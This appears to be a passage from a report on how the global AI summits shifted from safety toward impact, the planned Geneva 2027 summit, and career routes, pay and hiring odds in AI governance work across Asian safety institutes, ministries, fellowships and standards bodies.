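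The Commons could support longer-lasting work if someone paid for it. Each entry records what an AI project achieved and what money, technology and staff it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India that is now being tested in Africa. Singh and Shruti Mittal argue in their essay that the Commons needs continuous checking and updating, a permanent host institution and stable funding, and that it should include failed projects. An editor and a few researchers could probably do most of this work, but the governments that endorsed the declaration did not agree to pay them.

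### From safety to action to impact

The British called their meeting the AI Safety Summit, the French held an AI Action Summit and the Indians an AI Impact Summit. The declarations changed too. Bharadwaj counted how often each one refers to AI safety:

| Summit | References to AI safety | Who endorsed the declaration | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | both signed |
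| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU | both signed |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | neither signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | both signed |

The references come from Singh and colleagues, but the country counts for Seoul and New Delhi come from the official lists, which differ slightly from theirs.

Work on the risks of advanced AI may have lost its place at the summits. The table supports this reading, and so does a change of name. The working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing AI systems. In the declaration, governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", which looks like the same project without the word "safety". The United States also rejected any mechanism for governing AI globally in its Delhi statement. Bharadwaj sees little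 interest among the leading AI countries in an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy.

Counting words exaggerates the change, though. The Delhi programme included sessions on international AI safety coordination, where ministers and safety experts discussed how developing countries could influence standards. The network of safety institutes published its consensus document on evaluations in the same month. Specialists were still working on safety, but the leaders' declaration no longer gave that work much political support.

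Others welcome the new agenda. Rai credits India with widening the discussion to include development and bridging divisions between richer and poorer countries. Singh and colleagues argue that getting AI to the people who could benefit from it is as legitimate a purpose for international cooperation as safety. Governments with overstretched hospitals and schools have good reason to ask whether AI can help, and whether it works in the languages their citizens speak. They had less opportunity to ask these questions at earlier summits.

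The new agenda also attracted more signatures, including those of China and Russia. These are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because endorsing the declaration commits a country to very little. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the text was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. It signed the Delhi text, although that is hardly stronger on either point.

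For someone trained to study the most dangerous capabilities of AI, the first reading suggests applying to a safety institute and treating summits as places to meet people, since a summit secretariat with Delhi's priorities would have little use for a specialist in biological weapons. The second reading suggests using the same skills on different problems. For example, a health chatbot that is reliable in English may give bad advice in Marathi, and someone has to design a test for that. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October that India had produced no AI safety benchmarks.

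In India the second route is more realistic for now. The IndiaAI Mission's projects deal with problems such as bias and deepfakes, and the government's listed themes do not include the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will be much smaller. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, offered Geneva as the host city while in Delhi, according to Swissinfo (2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of its two priorities is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, so the word "safe" is back on the agenda. The other is AI as a source of prosperity for all, which continues India's approach.

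The Swiss government has given unusually detailed information about who is organising the summit. On 12 August 2026 it appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate with overall responsibility for coordination, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). She will help decide what the summit is about, bring in senior people and encourage projects that could result from it. The department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, working with the foreign and economic departments.

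Bharadwaj had suggested in April that Switzerland start a discussion about a laboratory like CERN to audit AI models for the whole world. Gianotti would be an obvious person to lead that discussion, but the government said it chose her for her international experience and contacts. It did not mention a laboratory, so job-seekers can't count on one being created.

The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, is confident that it will succeed despite the rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). If half the money went on staff, at an assumed 150,000 francs each per year, it would pay for 20 people for one year. The number of new posts will be lower if the departments lend staff.

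A secretariat like this needs people who can draft texts with other governments, arrange ministers' visits, plan the programme and manage sponsors. The Swiss will accept sponsorship but say it will not affect the agenda or the political results, so someone will also have to enforce that rule. Most of this work will end soon after June 2027. A candidate would have to join by early that year to have much influence on the summit.

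Some of the work will be outside government. The association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, is planning a large side event and a national AI action plan, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Side events need speakers, researchers and organisers, and are usually easier for a newcomer to join than the negotiations.

### The UN's dialogue and later hosts

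The United Nations held its own meeting, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is almost twice as many countries as endorsed the Delhi declaration. A small country that can follow only one of the two processes may choose the UN, where it already has diplomats.

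The Swiss treat the dialogue as a supplement to the summits, and Rösti used his speech there to announce the dates of the Geneva summit. He was speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that he wanted the process to be open to more than governments. If the UN agrees, non-governmental organisations will have more reason to employ people in Geneva. American opposition to global governance of AI makes the dialogue less likely to lead to a new agency with a large staff.

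A diplomat at a mission in Geneva may have to prepare for both the dialogue and the summit, and a think tank may ask the same foundation to fund its work on both. Experience with one helps with the other, since many of the same governments will attend and many of the same arguments will come up.

The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028. In July 2026 Japan also committed to hosting one soon, but it has no confirmed year. If the summits stay annual and neither of the next two hosts withdraws, Japan's first opportunity will be in 2029. Switzerland had finished its initial preparations by January 2026, 17 months before its summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). On a similar schedule, Japan would need to start assembling a team in late 2027 or early 2028.

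## How to enter this work

Most employers in this field want people who can test AI systems or write policy. They also need diplomatic skills, but usually for senior jobs or ministry careers. Employers rarely ask for a degree in AI governance, and experience in cybersecurity, healthcare or nuclear engineering can be as useful.

### What employers want

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* page covers most of the skills this work requires. The institute wants people who have drafted policies or guidelines on safe AI, studied AI ethics, or worked with frameworks for judging whether a system is safe. It also wants people who can measure how well language models perform and try to get past their safeguards. It values experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare, where engineers must show that a system won't fail dangerously. Candidates need enough English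 for technical discussions.

Nobody needs all of this. Taewhi Lee, the institute's lead researcher on safety frameworks, has a doctorate in computer science, and his research interests include large-scale data processing, according to his profile from a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, *Taewhi LEE*, 2025).

*AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), J-AISI's guide to hiring and secondment, requires every applicant to have a basic knowledge of AI, digital technology, risk management and security, and to be able to write guidelines or teaching materials. The institute also asks for a score of 730 out of 990 on TOEIC, a test of business English. It describes this as the minimum for reading English without strain, so a negotiator would need much better English.

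For technical posts, a doctorate helps but is not always necessary. *Fixed Term Researcher* (2026), a job advertisement from J-AISI's partner the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), called for a PhD or equivalent achievements to test AI models and find software vulnerabilities. But in 2025 NICT had advertised a job evaluating the safety of generative AI that called for programming, machine learning and cloud computing skills and did not ask for a doctorate. In Singapore, *Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026), from the state research agency A*STAR, required a PhD for AI safety researchers.

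Policy posts are open to a wider range of people. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, advertised a job on the national AI strategy in *Senior Manager (Policy & Strategy)* (2026). It accepted backgrounds from law to mathematics and the humanities, but wanted a strong understanding of AI. Technical institutes also hire policy staff. A 2025 job at NICT involved following AI security policy in the United States, China and elsewhere, writing regular reports for Japanese agencies and advising on standards. The National University of Singapore's *Research Fellow, AI & Technology Risk* (2026) was a post for someone to study how the public sees AI risks.

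The most diplomatic of the recent posts was *Deputy Director, AI Governance and Safety* (2026) at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The deputy director would manage relations with the United States, the EU, the UK and China, and coordinate testing with the international network. Applicants needed at least 15 years' experience, including eight in management. A year earlier, IMDA's more junior *Manager / Senior Manager (AI Governance)* post required only three years. J-AISI is less demanding. For international work, it wants experience of cross-border coordination, or just an interest in it, and it welcomes applicants from non-profits and companies' government-relations teams.

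Think tanks in Asia often want applicants who speak a language besides English. The East Asian Institute at NUS listed technology governance among the fields for a research post and made Chinese essential. Applicants had to submit two samples of published work by 15 January 2026. In *Policy Fellow* (2026), APLN, a Seoul-based think tank on nuclear and regional security, preferred Mandarin speakers and wanted applicants in a time zone within three hours of Korea's. That job was not about AI, but a think tank that adds AI to its regional work is likely to look for similar people.

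### Joining a ministry first

Japan, South Korea and India require their diplomats to be citizens. Most enter through a national exam, train, and then move between postings. They can ask for a technology post, but the ministry decides, so getting one may take several years. This is still the main way into embassy work on AI. Experience in telecoms, trade or data policy in the meantime makes an official a more obvious choice for a technology post.

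One of J-AISI's deputy directors had this kind of career. He worked at the communications ministry, the Japanese consulate-general in Sydney and the Cabinet Office's medical data team before joining the institute full time.

Singapore also recruits from outside in mid-career. The posts at IMDA and the digital ministry were openly advertised, without a published salary.

### Arranging a secondment

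A company employee who wants to join J-AISI on secondment first has to persuade their employer. The employer then signs a contract with IPA, the agency that hosts the institute. IPA pays the employer at IPA's own salary rates, so a company that pays more presumably covers the difference. Most secondees work full time, but people with rare expertise can come two or three days a week. Officials lent by ministries were expected to stay for one or two years.

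J-AISI tries to make secondment attractive to employers. Secondees spend a day each month back at their company, where they report on their work and ask what the company needs. The company gets early information, as far as confidentiality allows, and can propose changes. It can also bid for projects, except those its secondee works on directly. These terms create a risk that guidelines will suit the companies that lend staff. J-AISI says it reviews proposals before acting on them.

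People who can't leave their jobs can take part in smaller ways. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) pays some outside specialists by the hour, while members of its working groups are unpaid. J-AISI says about ten companies joined a task force on its testing tool in October 2025. The institute also invited private security firms to a January 2026 exercise in Singapore, where teams tried to make AI systems misbehave. Such exercises may be the easiest way for employees of those firms to meet the institute's staff.

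### Applying directly

Applicants to the Korean institute have to use ETRI's recruitment site, because ETRI hosts the institute. In Japan, people who join J-AISI directly become IPA employees. They normally work in the office, though some remote work is possible.

In March 2026 IPA introduced a new type of contract for senior J-AISI specialists. Under IPA's rule on fixed-term specialists, they can earn between ¥9 million and ¥20.55 million a year, and IPA's president can agree a different figure in special cases. They can stay for up to five years, including renewals, and get no retirement allowance. This partly solves the institute's problem with civil-service pay, but only for people with advanced expertise who can also manage others.

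Applicants who don't speak Japanese may do better at a partner laboratory than at J-AISI. In 2026 NICT advertised a research post on AI and cybersecurity that required English, while Japanese was an advantage but not required. J-AISI's hiring guide is in Japanese, and much of the institute's work is writing guidance for Japanese businesses.

Nationality matters more at the OECD. The OECD's *Junior Policy Analysts* (2025) advertised several posts working on AI policy and GPAI. Applicants needed two years' experience, fluent English or French and some knowledge of the other language. Citizens of GPAI countries could apply, so Indians were eligible although India is not an OECD member. The OECD's *AI Solutions Architect* (2026) was open only to nationals of OECD countries, which excluded Indians. That post mainly involved building AI tools for the OECD's own staff, so a job title alone is a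 poor guide to whether a post involves governance.

South Koreans could find that vacancy on their foreign ministry's careers site for international organisations. The site also covers the Junior Professional Officer (JPO) scheme, through which governments pay for their own citizens to work at such organisations early in their careers. In 2026, Germany offered a two-year JPO post at the OECD, with a possible third year, that required two years' work experience (OECD's *JPO*). The OECD also has its own two-year entry-level posts, such as the one in OECD's *Young Associate, Productivity, Innovation and Entrepreneurship Division, Science, Technology and Innovation Directorate*.

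Published pay varies widely, partly because the jobs differ in seniority. The table includes a post at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, listed in *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship Positions in Probabilistic Programming / AI Safety* (2025).

| Post | Contract | Published pay |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI senior specialist, 2026 | up to 5 years | ¥9 million to ¥20.55 million a year |
| NICT researcher with a PhD or equivalent, 2026 | to March 2027, renewable up to 5 years | ¥541,000 to ¥558,000 a month |
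| NICT safety evaluator, 2025 | to March 2026, renewable up to 5 years | ¥459,000 to ¥682,000 a month |
| NTU postdoctoral researcher, 2025 | 2 years | S$8,000 to S$12,000 a month |
| OECD junior policy analyst, 2025 | depends on the post | from €5,902 a month |
| OECD AI solutions architect, 2026 | 3 years, renewable | from €6,838 a month |

The OECD salaries are free of French income tax.

### Fellowships and think tanks

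A fellowship is a short paid placement in which people work on a project with guidance from a specialist. It gives them something to show an employer and a few people who can recommend them. The following programmes had dates in 2026 or 2027:

| Fellowship | Dates | Place | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | London | £12,000 and travel support |
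| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | 1 June to 21 August 2026 | Washington or remote | $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows |
| SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* | 21 September to 4 December 2026 | Singapore | S$5,000 a month, housing and travel |
| *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship 2026* | 10 January to 1 March 2026 | Sydney | not given |
| Asia House Fellowship | 2026–27, 12 months | anywhere | £24,000 |

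GovAI is a research organisation in London, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an American non-profit. The Asia House programme covers business and policy in Asia and the Middle East, so an applicant would have to propose AI as the subject.

Applicants need to plan well ahead. GovAI closed applications for its January 2027 fellowship in July 2026 and scheduled a paid work test for August, interviews for September and decisions for October. It can sponsor a visa, but for part of the process applicants have to stay in the country where they apply. IAPS lets people work remotely, which avoids the need for a visa, but IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship* says the organization can't hire in every country.

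The Singapore programme may suit Asian applicants better. Its mentors come from institutions including NUS, Tsinghua, Fudan and Oxford, and fellows can write policy briefs as well as research papers. But the organisers want people with a record of strong technical work, so it is not an easy way in for a generalist.

After a fellowship, the next step is usually a fixed-term research or policy job. GovAI hires research fellows for two years at a time (*Research Fellow*). Some non-profits have also recruited in Asia. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, sought someone in Seoul to follow Korea's AI legislation and build relationships (*Republic of Korea Representative*). In 2024 Concordia AI advertised a job in Singapore that included writing recommendations for international summits (*Research Manager/Researcher, International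 AI Governance*).

### Working on standards

Standards committees are a slower route, but they are open to people in ordinary engineering jobs. The international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes standards that companies and testing laboratories can use worldwide. Countries take part through national committees. A newcomer usually joins one through an employer or industry association, comments on drafts, and may later represent the country or edit a standard. The employer normally pays for the time and travel.

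Jeon Jong-hong, a principal researcher at ETRI, proposed a standard on how to test AI systems and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist. It took them five years, and SC 42's parent organisations published it in November 2025, according to ETRI. Projects on AI in medical devices, backed by Korea's food and drug ministry, funded the work. Jeon is now editing a standard on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is due in December 2027.

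In Japan, members of J-AISI's standards team act as secretaries for the national SC 42 committee and coordinate its votes. They also chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese standards, and each committee met six times. This work requires patience and careful drafting more than research talent. It can also lead to a senior post, such as the one in IMDA's *Deputy Director AI Trust* (2026), whose duties include representing Singapore on standards committees.

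### Career advice in Asian conditions

GovAI says that people can work in AI governance without becoming researchers, though many assume otherwise. It says that operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers are among the most sought-after in the field, and it therefore encourages people with experience in events, fundraising or management to apply.

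This is good advice for someone who wants to work at a non-profit or help run a summit, but it is less useful for joining a safety institute in Japan or Korea. IPA and ETRI already have staff for contracts and personnel, and when J-AISI needed three more administrators, it asked ministries to lend them. The Korean institute's list of skills is almost entirely about policy, research and testing.

GovAI's record is also mostly Western. GovAI mentions former fellows in the American, British and EU governments, but none in Asian ones. A London fellowship can teach someone the subject and help them meet people from the British institute, but it can't replace citizenship, fluent Japanese or a civil service job. An official in Tokyo or Delhi may gain more by asking for a transfer to a technology team.

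J-AISI, by contrast, encourages people to treat the institute as a stage in their career and then move to a company, university or international body, because they will have learned how testing, regulation and standards fit together. This advice comes from a recruitment brochure, so the institute has an interest in making the prospects sound good. But it is consistent with the institute's contracts, which limit specialists to five years.

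### How many openings to expect

An institute with 30 staff and 15% annual turnover would have four or five openings a year (30 × 0.15 = 4.5). Doubling its staff would create a one-time addition of 30 posts, as many as turnover at its original size would produce in almost seven years. After that, 15% turnover among 60 staff would create nine openings a year.

Only a few of these openings will suit any one person. If secondees fill half of them and a third of the rest are for policy specialists, a policy specialist can apply for 0.75 jobs a year, or about one every 16 months. If each job has ten equally good applicants, the specialist's chance of getting at least one of *n* jobs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

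| Plan over three years | Suitable openings | Chance of a job |
|---|---|---|
| One institute that doesn't grow | 2.25 | 21% |
| One institute that doubles | 7.25 | 53% |
| Five institutes that don't grow | 11.25 | 69% |

The second row leaves out turnover among the new staff. The assumptions are also generous in one respect, because only 20 of the 35 people at J-AISI worked full time in December 2025.

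Someone who prepares for a single institute is relying on it to expand, which depends on politicians and budgets. Applying to five employers improves the odds more than waiting for one institute to double in size. Most people can't apply to five national institutes because of citizenship and language, so their other four applications will have to be to ministries, universities, think tanks and companies in the same country.

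### When to apply

Governments announce institutes at summits but usually hire later. Korea, for example, announced its institute in May 2024 and planned to bring in new staff from 2025. The best time to look for a new post is therefore the year after a summit. The summit itself is more useful for meeting people, especially at side events, where institute staff often speak.

The secretariat that runs a summit hires well before the event, so anyone who wants to work on the Geneva summit needs to look now. GovAI's winter fellowship ends about ten weeks before the summit, which is late to join the secretariat but early enough to help a think tank with a side event.

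In Japan, the timing of hiring depends more on the financial year, which starts in April, than on the summits. NICT's yearly contracts end on 31 March, and the government asked for its 2026 secondees to start between April and July. Applicants should start looking the previous autumn or winter.

### How to judge a vacancy

Before accepting a job, an applicant should find out:

- **Where the salary comes from.** Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), another of J-AISI's partners, makes this unusually clear. The jobs in AIST's *Type C* depend on money from outside projects, while those in AIST's *Type B* are tenured.
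- **How long the contract can last.** "Renewable" may hide a limit. The post in OECD's *Policy Researcher (Economics)* (2026) started at 13 months and could last no more than 36. For an hourly-paid programming job, AIST made renewal depend partly on the budget.
- **Who the legal employer is.** A permanent host such as ETRI may have other work to offer if the institute closes.
- **Who else would pay for the same skills.** A person who has tested models or written risk guidelines can show the results to other employers. It is harder to show what one person contributed to a summit declaration.

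The last question matters most, because the institutes have so few posts that this would be a poor career plan without demand elsewhere. In Singapore, at least, that demand exists. The government's technology agency, GovTech, wanted a product manager in 2026 to make AI systems across the public sector safe and fair. The national research programme AI Singapore (2026) was looking for an AI governance manager in September. In August, a large financial company wanted someone to oversee its AI risks, according to Eames Consulting's recruitment notice, *AI Risk & Governance Manager* (2026).

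There is less evidence of this demand in Japan, Korea and India, though Korea's institute wants private companies to take on much of its testing. Testers and risk specialists have the most alternatives. People who mainly negotiate texts have fewer, so a permanent ministry job is worth more to them than a better-paid institute contract.
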